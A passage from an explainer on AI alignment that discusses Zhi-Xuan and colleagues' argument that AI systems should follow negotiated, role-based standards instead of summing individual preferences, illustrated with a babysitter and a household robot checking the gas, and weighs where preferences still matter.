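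A single number also fails to represent values that people cannot compare. Someone torn between caring for a parent and pursuing a career may have no fixed rate at which they would trade one for the other. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that such a person is not irrational, so a machine should not treat the lack of a complete ranking as an error. This challenges the notation that gives each person one θ.

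They propose that an AI system should instead follow standards that suit its social role and that the people it affects could negotiate and accept despite their different values. People already judge doctors and babysitters this way. A good babysitter does not add up the wishes of the parents, the child and the neighbours, or simply obey whoever is paying. A household robot might have a duty to check the gas because that is part of looking after a home responsibly.

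Preferences would still matter a good deal under the proposal. No standard for household robots will determine where a particular owner's mugs should go, so the robot still has to learn that from the owner. People negotiating a standard also need to know what each of them would have to give up, which depends partly on their preferences. And negotiation can favour people who have money or time, or who are the loudest, much as the thermostat favoured the flatmate who was better at exaggerating. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues offer a better account of why the gas check should not depend on a sum of likes and dislikes, but the neighbours would still need a say in writing the standard.
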